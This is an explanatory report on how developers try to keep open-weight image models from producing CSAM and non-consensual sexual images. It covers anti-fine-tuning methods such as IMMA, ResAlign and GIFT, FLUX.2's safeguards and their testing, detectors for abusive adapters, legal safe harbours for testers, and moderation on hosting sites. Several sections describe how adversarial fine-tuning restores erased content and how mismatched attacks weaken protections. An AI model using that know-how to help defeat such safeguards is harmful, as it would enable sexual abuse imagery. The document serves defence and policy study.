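The developer chooses the starting weights and the adversary trains from there, so the developer has to judge any choice of weights by what an adversary could later make of it. Let θ be the weights at release and A_k(θ) the weights after an adversary has fine-tuned the model for k steps. In simplified form, the developer looks for the θ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

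L_harm(A_k(θ)) − λ L_ok(θ)

L_harm is the model's error on prohibited pictures, which should stay high even after the adversary's training. L_ok is its error on permitted pictures, which should stay low, and λ sets how much priority the developer gives to that second goal. The problem has two levels because the adversary changes the weights to reduce L_harm, while the developer looks for starting weights from which the adversary can't reduce it much.

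*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ResAlign, a method of this kind. One round of its training goes as follows.

1. The program copies the current weights and picks a simulated adversary at random: some pictures, a fine-tuning method and a number of steps.
2. It fine-tunes the copy as that adversary would.
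3. It measures how harmful the copy has become, and estimates how a small change to the original weights would have altered the result.
4. It discards the copy, repeats the process with other adversaries and averages the estimates.
5. It adjusts the original weights so that the copies would have turned out less harmful. The same adjustment makes the original itself less harmful and keeps its behaviour on ordinary prompts close to that of the unedited model.

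The third step is the difficult one. Fine-tuning is a chain of small changes, and an exact calculation has to follow the effect of the starting weights through every link. On one high-end processor, Li, Gu and colleagues could do this for only three steps. Some earlier methods simply assume that moving the starting point moves the end point by the same amount. ResAlign treats the fine-tuned model as a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying close to the starting weights. In the simplest case, with a single weight, the compromise is the value θ′ that minimises

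(h/2)(θ′ − m)² + (1/2)(θ′ − θ)²

where m is the value that fits the new pictures best and h is the strength of their pull. The solution is θ′ = (θ + hm)/(1 + h), so moving the starting weight by one unit moves the end point by 1/(1 + h). If h is 1, half of the developer's change survives the fine-tuning. If h is 9, only a tenth survives. The developer controls nothing but the starting point, and the starting point matters less the harder the new pictures pull.

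A model's resistance also depends on which adversaries the developer simulated. Suppose two sets of weights generate permitted images equally well. After 20 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the error on prohibited images is 0.9 with the first set and 0.7 with the second. After 200 steps, it is 0.2 with the first and 0.6 with the second. A developer who simulates only 20 steps will choose the first set, even though it is much less resistant to an adversary who fine-tunes for 200.

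### IMMA

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) was an early attempt to make image models resist harmful fine-tuning. It started with copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had erased one of ten objects or one of eight artists' styles, then made each copy harder to retrain on the erased concept. To save computing time, it simulates only one step of the adversary's training in each round.

Zheng and Yeh tested models with an erased object by fine-tuning them on new pictures of that object. After three passes through the pictures without IMMA, a classifier recognised the object 45.5% of the time, up from 1.3%. With IMMA, the rate reached only 2.2%. For artists' styles, they tracked the models over 20 passes of fine-tuning, and the protected models stayed further from the style throughout.

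IMMA also made the models much worse at producing permitted images. Recognition of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%, and in the model protected against garbage trucks it fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. IMMA's objective rewards failure on the prohibited concept but has no term for permitted images, which probably explains much of the damage.

IMMA also did less well with nudity than with golf balls and parachutes. After fine-tuning on nude pictures, the model without IMMA produced about 40% as much detectable nudity as the original Stable Diffusion, and the model with IMMA about 20%. IMMA therefore roughly halved the nudity, while the average reduction for objects was twentyfold. In a separate test, Zheng and Yeh tried to stop an ordinary model from learning ten particular items. With one fine-tuning method, the protected model copied two of them, a chair and a lighthouse, more closely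 than the unprotected model did.

### ResAlign

Li, Gu and colleagues also worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they targeted adult sexual content in general. They used 931 prompts that tend to produce sexual pictures and counted how often a detector flagged the result. Then they fine-tuned each model for 200 steps on harmless pictures and counted again.

They compared ResAlign with several other methods. One, from Pan, Gao and colleagues' *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, tries to separate harmful from harmless pictures in the model's internal representation. The table shows the share of pictures that were flagged. For Pan and colleagues' method, it gives the result for the safer of two versions.

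| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on pictures of characters and art styles | After fine-tuning on pictures that Stable Diffusion users had made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36.0% | – | – |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| Pan and colleagues | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| IMMA | – | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

ResAlign did best by a wide margin, and its rate stayed low when the team extended fine-tuning to 500 steps. It also worked on Stable Diffusion 2, the larger SDXL and two community models, with rates of 3.1% to 8.7% after fine-tuning.

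The protection still lost a good deal of its strength. By the formula that Creţu and colleagues used for data filtering, a user of the newly protected model would need about 2,100 attempts to be 95% sure of getting a sexual picture. After the less favourable of the two harmless fine-tunings, he would need 43. With the original model he would need seven. (These are rough figures, since some prompts work much better than others.)

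Deliberate retraining is a harder test. As the team mixed more sexually explicit pictures into the training set, ResAlign's rate rose, though it stayed below those of the other methods. In two tests that used only explicit pictures, the rate reached about 24%, which corresponds to roughly 11 attempts. Li, Gu and colleagues claim only to have made such retraining harder. They acknowledge that perfect resistance may be impossible, because an adversary can treat the missing content as something new to learn, and image models learn new things quickly.

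ResAlign only slightly reduced the quality of ordinary pictures by the usual measures. The FID score, where lower is better, rose from 16.9 to 18.2, while the version of Pan and colleagues' method in the table scored 47.2. People could still teach the protected model a particular dog or an art style almost as well as before. But ResAlign makes the model produce distorted pictures for unsafe prompts, and sometimes for harmless prompts that resemble them. Combining ResAlign with ESD's erasure method can reduce this problem, but the combined model's rate of unsafe images was 6.1% before fine-tuning and 8% to 12% afterwards.

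Much of ResAlign's advantage came from the variety of its simulated adversaries. With a fixed adversary, the rate after fine-tuning was 18.3%. Varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2%, and also varying the training methods and settings lowered it to 1.9%. In a further experiment, the protection depended on the match between the simulated method and the real one.

| Method simulated during ResAlign's training | Flagged after full fine-tuning | Flagged after fine-tuning with LoRA |
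|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning only | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| LoRA only | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Both | 3.0% | 5.1% |

Simulating both methods nearly closed the gaps. But developers can simulate only the methods they think of, and people will invent others after the model's release.

### Longer tests and a broader challenge

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this dependence by not simulating a particular attack. It alternates between training the model on safe pictures and making it worse at the prohibited concept. The second step also pushes the signals inside the network towards random noise, because a model that draws a concept badly may still hold information about it that fine-tuning could recover.

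The team applied GIFT to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 26 objects, ten art styles and adult sexual content as the prohibited concepts. A model from which ESD had erased Van Gogh's style relearned it within 100 fine-tuning steps. With GIFT, the style did not return until about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce its training images but still could not generate a cat in Van Gogh's style when prompted. For adult content, the team's sample images from the GIFT model were still noisy or failed as late as step 2,500.

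IMMA blocked Van Gogh's style for longer than GIFT, but it made the model worse at generating and learning unrelated concepts. GIFT preserved more of that ability but let the model relearn some of the style. Abdalla and colleagues protected each model against only one concept, and they warn that a protected model may get worse at generating safe images that resemble prohibited ones.

Two later proposals are harder to judge as protection against abusers. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents both an attack that restores erased content and a defence, DiMUM, that withstands this attack better than existing methods. DiMUM may do less well against attacks designed by other people. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes restricting later fine-tuning so that it can't make the changes most likely to revive an erased concept.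 A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose this restriction, but a person who trains a model on their own computer could leave it out.

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (November 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues ran the same test on four existing methods, including IMMA and the newer CLAMP, which was designed to last for thousands of steps. For image generation, they used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the styles of five artists. They changed one part of the attack at a time, so that it no longer matched the one the developer had simulated.

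These changes required few resources and substantially weakened the protection. In many cases the protected model relearned the prohibited ability nearly as well as an unprotected one, and in some it learned at least as fast. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made the protection look stronger than it was because the attackers in them were too similar to the simulated ones. Zheng and Yeh had shown that IMMA's protection carried over between two fine-tuning methods, but that result did not reliably predict how it would hold up under other changes.

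The four methods did not include ResAlign or GIFT. ResAlign's varied adversaries may make it more resistant, but its own results show a milder form of the same weakness.

The mismatch is worse for child safety. These methods need examples of what they are supposed to prevent, and Abdalla and colleagues list the difficulty of collecting representative examples among GIFT's limitations. Developers can't lawfully hold CSAM, so they would have to use a substitute, most likely adult sexual content. The simulated adversary would then differ from the real one in the most important respect, its training images, and developers could not lawfully test how much this mattered.

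### Evidence from language models

A developer can also leave unwanted material out of the training data from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that this made language models much more resistant to retraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, either on a full collection of text or on a version without documents related to biological weapons. They used fairly harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the collection. A second version used a classifier to keep some of these documents in the last stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

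The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

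These 10,000 steps can't be compared directly with the 600 that GIFT withstood, because the amount of training in a step varies between experiments. Each step in the language experiment covered about 30,000 tokens of text. The useful comparison is within that experiment, where a model that had never learned the material resisted fine-tuning far longer than one that had learned it and then had it suppressed.

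There is good reason to doubt that image models would behave the same way. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts that appear in only a few documents. It has not worked reliably against toxic language, perhaps because producing offensive text requires no special facts. Prohibited pictures don't clearly belong to either category. But if a model can produce them by combining things it learned separately from lawful pictures, filtering out the prohibited ones leaves most of what it needs in the training data.

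In the closest equivalent for images, an experiment by Creţu and colleagues, fine-tuning cancelled the benefit of filtering the training data. Their filter was imperfect, but that can't fully explain the result, because they also taught a model a cartoon character that was new to it. O'Brien and colleagues could also use a cruder filter, since a language model can lose 8% of its training text without obvious harm, whereas removing children from an image model's training data made its pictures of related subjects worse.

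Access to training material is another difference. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very many, because anyone who can run 100 can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good text to train on. Their biology collection came from a larger project that spent more than $200,000 on all its datasets and tests. An offender who already has a collection of abuse images doesn't have that expense.

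Even in language models, the protection was incomplete, because the filtered models could still answer questions about the missing biology when someone supplied a relevant passage in the prompt. Adding a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

### Is a higher cost enough?

Critics of these methods argue that the tests understate what a determined adversary can do. Such a person can try several approaches, train for longer and keep whichever result works, while most experiments report an average over a few planned attempts. If a safeguard made today's adaptation methods ten times slower, an abuser would still need less than half a day, far short of the standard that Creţu and colleagues set for open weights. Only one person has to spend that time, because he can then share the adapter with others.

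An attacker can also train an adapter on any unprotected model, so the safeguard affects him only if he wants something that those models can't do.

Kamachee and colleagues defend such obstacles, and the history they describe partly supports them. Before 2022, making a convincing fake usually required photo-editing skill or considerable technical knowledge. When Stable Diffusion was released, people at first used it mainly to make sexual images of celebrities. Abuse of private individuals spread after others wrote software that made it easy to teach the model a new face. Ease of use seems to have mattered a great deal, but image quality was improving at the same time, so we can't tell from this history how much each contributed.

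The best experimental evidence for these defenses concerns fine-tuning by people who mean no harm. Most fine-tuning is for lawful purposes, and ResAlign greatly reduces the risk that an artist's adapted model will produce sexual images nobody asked for. Since people often build new models on top of adapted ones, a resistant base model could make many of the models derived from it safer.

It is less clear that the same safeguard would deter abusers. A teenager who puts a classmate's photograph into an undressing service never fine-tunes anything, so a model that is hard to retrain can hinder him only indirectly, by obstructing the people who make the adapters and run the services. Those people tend to have more skill and stronger motives than their users, but there are far fewer of them, and each one who gives up could leave many users without a tool. The experiments measure training steps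 and flagged pictures, so they provide little evidence of how many of these people would give up.

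## FLUX.2: layered safeguards and how they were tested

Most experiments on safeguards test one technique on a model that is several years old. Black Forest Labs, a German company whose founders include several of Stable Diffusion's original developers, combined multiple techniques in FLUX.2, a family of five open-weight models that generate and edit images. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes these safeguards and reports the results of tests by an outside firm.

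### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Before training, Black Forest Labs removed several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from its data, along with known CSAM identified with the IWF's help. It wanted to keep the models from learning abuse imagery directly, or adult sexual content that they could combine with ordinary pictures of children. Stability AI had made the same choice for Stable Diffusion 2. Creţu and colleagues instead removed images of children from the training data, so their results don't show how well this filter works. Black Forest Labs gives no figures for what the filter missed.

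The company then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. This has the same aim as concept erasure, though the company doesn't name its method. It trained the models to resist misuse of uploaded photographs as well as text prompts, which matters because undressing services start from a photograph.

These two safeguards are part of the weights, but the others depend on whoever runs the model. Black Forest Labs supplies filters, and its licence for the three largest models forbids unlawful use and requires users to run filters. It released the two smallest models, which are the easiest to run at home, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no such conditions. But the company reports that its lighter models, including these two, had the fewest vulnerabilities in testing.

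On its own servers, the company filters content, reports to NCMEC and labels images as AI-generated. After a release, it looks for misuse among its customers and in the open developer community, bans users and asks websites to remove offending material. This monitoring may catch a business that advertises an abusive service, but not someone using the model offline.

### What Cinder measured

Black Forest Labs commissioned Cinder, an online safety company, to test all five models before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded pictures, to try to obtain CSAM or sexual images of identifiable adults. People then classified the results. For CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features, in line with legal definitions. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of the models, and ran the same evaluation on popular open-weight models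 from other developers.

The FLUX.2 models produced less than a tenth as many violations as the other developers' models, and 77% to 98% fewer than their own earlier versions. The second comparison is more informative about the safeguards, because unrelated models differ in many ways besides safety. It also suggests that filtering the training data was not enough, since the later fine-tuning still had many violations to remove.

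But Black Forest Labs published only each model's violations as a proportion of the worst model's, so a reader can't tell how often any of them failed. Suppose that another developer's model failed on 50% of the prompts and a FLUX.2 model on 5%. By the formula that Creţu and colleagues used, a user would need 59 attempts to be 95% sure of getting a prohibited picture from FLUX.2. If the rates were 5% and 0.5%, the user would need 598. The company could describe either result as a tenfold improvement, but at ten seconds per picture, the attempts would take about ten minutes in the first case and about an hour and 40 minutes in the second.

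The published rates also combine CSAM with sexual images of adults, so there is no separate result for CSAM. The tests differed between models, because some of the other developers' models could not handle both text and uploaded pictures, and Cinder tested those with only one or the other.

Black Forest Labs was Cinder's client, used the results to decide what to release, and published them itself. That is a reason to want more detail, though not to think the results are false. The company could not responsibly publish the prompts, because they would help abusers, but it could have published its own models' failure rates without that risk.

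Cinder also found that standard moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining violations. This finding is useful to businesses that run FLUX.2 with the filters on, but it does not apply to private users who switch them off.

The largest gap concerns fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification". It expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power that an abuser needs, and they may. But light fine-tuning has restored erased objects in other models, and Cinder's results don't show that FLUX.2 is different. Black Forest Labs could lawfully have run a partial test by fine-tuning its models on adult sexual pictures, as ResAlign's developers did with theirs.

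### When the test may be a crime

Cinder's staff were looking for pictures that might be CSAM, and Black Forest Labs does not explain how the two companies dealt with the legal risk. No US federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether a model can generate CSAM, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025).

The uncertainty affects even specialists. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would test more itself if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to review CSAM.

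According to its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI prompts its models for adult nudity and sexual activity and treats the results as indicators of whether they could generate CSAM. It also worked with a British police unit, the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, which tested Stable Diffusion 3 before release and could not get it to generate CSAM. The company says it tested all of its models and found CSAM-related problems in none of them.

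Adult content is a sensible warning sign, but it does not show how readily a model would combine that content with pictures of children. The 0% is also hard to interpret because Stability AI says it fine-tunes a model further if testing reveals a harmful capability, but does not say whether a model fixed this way would count as having had a problem.

The police test is better evidence because it covered the illegal content itself, but the company does not say how many attempts the unit made. When n attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit would be about 10% after 30 failed attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. The company also reports no tests done after fine-tuning.

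Other teams can repeat experiments that use harmless proxies, such as a child wearing glasses, and fine-tune the models as much as they like, but the results may not apply to CSAM.

### Examining an adapter without making a picture

A fourth group, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, generated no images. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) examines how an adapter changes the signals inside a model. Its method, Gaussian probing, is named after the Gaussian (bell-curve) noise that diffusion models start from.

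1. The program loads the adapter into its base model and supplies random noise, with no prompt.
2. The model starts to remove the noise, and the program records the signals in certain middle layers at each step.
3. The program repeats this with other samples of noise and averages the signals.
4. A classifier compares the average with those of adapters whose training content is already known.

For one layer, the average is

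Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

where Δ is the adapter, νⱼ is one of m samples of noise, and Hₜ is the layer's signal at step t of T. A single sample of noise produces signals that are largely accidental. Averaging many of them leaves the lasting effect of the adapter, which depends on what it learned. The program never turns the signals into a picture.

The team tested the method on adapters that specialise in CSAM, which authorised organisations kept and the researchers never possessed. For comparison, the team used around 1,000 adapters from Civitai with ordinary content or adult sexual content. The last column of the table shows how much the method could be missing, based on the same statistical reasoning as above.

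| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | CSAM adapters detected | Highest true miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

*New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, MIT's July 2026 press release as republished by WebWire, gives the accuracy as 100%. The method did identify every CSAM adapter, but it also wrongly flagged some ordinary adapters: under 1% with the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% with FLUX.1-dev, for which the team could use only four noise samples instead of 512. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in real use.

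False alarms would matter on a large hosting site. Suppose a site receives 100,000 adapters, of which 100 specialise in CSAM. With an error rate of 4.2%, the method would flag all 100 and about 4,200 harmless ones, so only one flagged adapter in 43 would be abusive. With an error rate of 1%, it would be one in 11. Moderators can't lawfully generate pictures to settle doubtful cases, so the site would have to remove adapters on suspicion or pass them to an authorised body. Even at the higher error rate, though, the method would cut the number of adapters to check from 100,000 to about 4,300.

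The method detects whether someone trained an adapter directly on CSAM, so the press release is also too broad when it says the method determines whether a model can produce such material. The method does not assess base models, so Black Forest Labs could not have used it to determine whether FLUX.2 was safe to release. It is also not designed to catch people who combine several harmless adapters. But the sample does show that offenders had already adapted FLUX.1-dev, an earlier Black Forest Labs model. Cinder's evaluation of FLUX.2 left out this kind of misuse.

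Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, do not run the model at all. Their study, from the UK AI Security Institute, looks for the main direction in which an adapter pushes the output of each layer. In the simplest case, the adapter adds

ΔW x = γ (a · x) w

to the layer's output. Here x is the signal entering the layer, a is the cue that activates the adapter, w is the direction of the push, and γ is its strength. If someone makes the adapter stronger or weaker, γ changes but w does not, so w is a fairly stable clue to what the adapter learned. Real adapters are more complicated, but a standard calculation finds the strongest such direction in each layer, and it does not need a graphics processor.

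The researchers used apparent age as a proxy. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, then tested whether a classifier could identify the age group from an adapter's weights. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Gaussian probing did slightly better at distinguishing seven broader kinds of subject (0.986 against 0.976), and the two methods together did better than either alone. The age classifier made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures. It also usually recognised child faces in adapters built to conceal what they had learned.

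However, a hosting site needs to detect more than age. An adapter for illustrating children's books would probably also look like a "child" adapter, and the study did not test whether the method can distinguish it from one made for abuse. Africa and colleagues say their results do not guarantee that the method will work on real CSAM adapters. Their evidence comes from many adapters with harmless content, while Suriyakumar and colleagues' evidence comes from a few with illegal content. An obvious next step would be a combined test on collections held by authorised organisations.

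### Legal protection for testers

Britain has changed the law to let some organisations test AI models for CSAM directly. Previously, developers who generated illegal images during a safety test risked prosecution. In November 2025 the government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run these tests. Parliament included the change in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

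The Act does not authorise any tester by itself. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a delegated power, which means a minister has to make further regulations. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister Lord Hanson expected that Parliament would have to approve the regulations, that the government would authorise particular testers under strict conditions, and that breaking those conditions could be a crime. The defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

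Testers will need legal protection for the models they hold as well as the images they make, because the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to possess a CSA image generator. According to the factsheet, ministers will be able to permit possession for purposes such as testing what a model can do.

Of all these approaches, the British defence could produce the most direct evidence. An authorised tester could publish how often a model generates CSAM without publishing any images. If the regulations allow it, the tester could also measure how quickly fine-tuning defeats the safeguards. But such tests would create new illegal images, which someone would have to look at and which might leak. The government has promised that a group of experts will design safeguards for the data and for the researchers' wellbeing. The British defence also would not protect a tester working in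 California or Germany.

Riana Pfefferkorn has proposed that the US Congress pass a narrow safe harbour law to protect companies that test their models for CSAM. The Justice Department could instead promise publicly not to prosecute them, as it did in 2022 for security researchers who break into computer systems in good faith. But a later administration could withdraw that promise, and private agreements with individual companies would not help the rest of the industry. Arkansas law has an exception for testing, but it does not protect against federal charges.

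One objection is that an offender could claim to be a tester, so Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to a company's employees and contractors. She told Mithani that a safe harbour also faces political resistance, because some in Washington see it as a favour to big technology companies they think deserve punishment.

A bill in Congress, the *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (BillTrack50, 2025), would protect cloud companies that store CSAM for police and prosecutors. It passed one chamber in May 2026, but it would not protect anyone who tests a model.

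### Does one developer's care reduce harm?

Black Forest Labs had Cinder test other developers' models to assess marginal risk, the harm a new release adds beyond what existing models already make possible. The argument is that an offender who can't get what he wants from FLUX.2 can download a less protected model, so FLUX.2 gives him little that he didn't have before, and withholding it would protect few children.

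The same reasoning counts against the safeguards. If every offender switches to another model, protecting FLUX.2 prevents no more abuse than withholding it would. Black Forest Labs argues both that its release adds little risk and that its safeguards can meaningfully reduce misuse. Both claims can be partly true, but only if some offenders switch models and others give up.

A simple formula shows how much depends on this:

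harm prevented = N × b × (1 − s)

N is the number of people who would misuse the model if it had no safeguards, b is the share of them whom the safeguards stop, and s is the share of the people stopped who then succeed with another model. If N is 1,000, b is 90% and s is 80%, the safeguards prevent 180 people from making abusive images. If s is 99%, they prevent nine. Cinder's tests provide evidence about b but not about s.

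For committed offenders, such as those who stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5, s is probably close to 1. It is probably lower for casual users, and Kamachee and colleagues base their defence of small obstacles on those users.

They also provide some evidence that people who want sexual content prefer some models to others. They counted search results for ten popular families of open-weight video models. Two families accounted for 40% of the results on three general forums about AI pictures and videos, and 86% on three sexual forums. In a separate search of Civitai and another site, one family made up 13.6% of the non-sexual results but 0.7% of the sexual ones.

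Kamachee and colleagues conclude that a few developers' choices strongly influence where misuse happens. The figures support this, though picture quality and the supply of ready-made adapters may also have attracted users to the leading models. The searches covered sexual content in general, much of it presumably lawful. Misuse would also be concentrated in a few models if people switched away from better-protected ones, so a careful developer may keep most abuse away from its own model without much reducing the total.

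Developers have more reason to take care with a model that is likely to become the default. Many people use whichever model their software offers or their friends recommend, and programmers build services on popular models. In a sample of 63,288 adapters from a large hosting site, Africa and colleagues found that 69% of those with a known base model were made for FLUX models. A safeguard in such a widely used family can affect far more people than the same safeguard in an obscure one, but only if people adopt the protected version, which few did with Stable Diffusion 2. If FLUX.2 is as capable as Black Forest Labs says, users have less reason to stay with an older model.

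Comparing violation rates also leaves out popularity and image quality, which both increase the harm a model can do. A model that fails one-tenth as often as another but has 20 times as many people trying to misuse it could produce twice as many abusive images. If its images are also more realistic, older, weaker models are not full substitutes for it, and its release adds a risk that they did not pose.

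Comparing a model with the least protected ones can also make its developer look careful too easily. Nobody can withdraw those models, so there will always be a bad one to compare with, and a company could outperform it while doing much less than it reasonably could. A more demanding comparison would be with the best safeguards that other developers have shown to be practical.

The most important comparison for FLUX.2 is with FLUX.1-dev, because offenders have already made CSAM adapters for the older model and can keep using them. FLUX.2's safeguards will keep them from benefiting from a better model only if adapting it for abuse takes substantially more work than adapting FLUX.1-dev. Cinder did not measure that difference.

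## Civitai and Hugging Face: removing harmful models from hosting sites

Black Forest Labs decided how to train FLUX.2, but it can't control what other people make from the model. Many people who adapt an open-weight model publish the result on a hosting site such as Civitai or Hugging Face. The site stores the file, gives it a page with a description and sample pictures, and helps users find it. It can also refuse an upload, delete a file or ban an uploader.

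Hosting sites are a promising place to intervene because there are few of them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined the sexual image models shared on an anonymous forum where users make fake nudes. Of these models, 98.7% were on one archive site, and 99.6% of those had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. These two companies could therefore have stopped almost every model in the sample. But 63% of the archived models had already disappeared from their original site at least once, and people could still download them.

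### A few models dominate

Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten families of open-weight video models, including results on hosting sites. Each family had more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. The researchers looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most gave no usable counts, so they kept six Reddit forums, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models. On Civitai and the archive, they searched for each family with the site's sexual-content filter on and then off, and took the difference as the number of sexual results.

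Across Civitai and the archive, one model family made up 62% of the sexual models and 41% of the ordinary ones. It also accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91% of the rest. Much of its large share of sexual content on these sites therefore reflects its general popularity, though the gap between sexual and ordinary use was wider on Reddit.

The study provides less evidence about how concentrated hosting is among sites. Kamachee and colleagues chose sites that displayed counts, leaving out one that did not and another that moderates sexual content. They rely on earlier research for the claim that Civitai is by far the most prominent source of sexual models.

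They also assume that a model's use for sexual content in general indicates its use for abuse. This is reasonable for fake nudes of adults, which require much the same abilities as lawful pornography. It is less certain for CSAM, because a search of Civitai would miss the custom models that offenders trade on dark-web forums. The IWF found 202 such models on one forum.

A second count compared three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues give the number of sexual models adapted from each generation and the ratio of sexual to ordinary ones. The last two columns can be calculated from these figures.

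| Base model | Sexual models | Ordinary models (approximate) | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 76,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 900 | 17% |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 28,000 | 41% |

People had made about 200 times as many sexual models from version 1 as from version 2, and about 80 times as many ordinary ones. Most of the gap in sexual models therefore exists because few people adapted version 2 for anything. Sexual models also made up a smaller share of those adapted from version 2, which suggests that filtering discouraged sexual use, although Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or users' preferences may have contributed.

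### Models that imitate real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models that reproduce a real person's likeness. It collected every model on Civitai that its maker had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in all. Of these models, 80% were adapters. The first appeared in November 2022, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Some of the models imitated people who were not well known, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

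These models came from 2,804 users. Half of the users had uploaded only one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active uploaders could slow the supply.

They then examined Stable Diffusion and Flux models on both sites by hand, leaving out those with few downloads.

| Models examined | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 7,119 |
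| Of these, imitating a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Of these, imitating a real person | 186 (14.5%) | 1,085 (35%) |

Women were the subjects of about 96% of the models that imitated someone. Few of these models had openly sexual labels. On Civitai, 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude", but the site's rules gave makers a reason to avoid explicit labels. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so their counts show how many likenesses were available, not how many people used them for abuse.

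### Civitai: from bounties to a ban

Before 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people but prohibited sexual or suggestive depictions of them. It also banned photorealistic depictions of children. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the rule on real people covered pictures visible on the site. A model could comply if its sample pictures were innocent, even if its maker intended people to download it and produce sexual images.

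In 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, which let users offer virtual currency for a model or picture they wanted. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many bounties were for the likeness of a celebrity or influencer, and at least one was for the likeness of a private person. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and identified 323 that asked for depictions of real people, 289 of them women.

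Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. A notice telling users that pictures of real people must be suitable for work appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for real people but only 58% of the sexual ones. There were only 24 sexual requests, so about ten lacked the notice. This is evidence of patchy enforcement, but the study did not compare the rate of requests before and after the ban.

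After Civitai signed up to Thorn's principles in April 2024, it reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models made for photorealistic pictures of children, and took this as a sign that active enforcement can work. That is encouraging, but they judged models by their names, tags and descriptions, so they could have missed models that were not labelled accurately. The number of blocked uploads also doesn't show how many got through.

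The largest changes came after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had earlier criticised Stripe for serving sites such as Civitai while refusing business from the adult industry. In April 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site also stopped people from earning money from content showing real people, and made that content harder to find.

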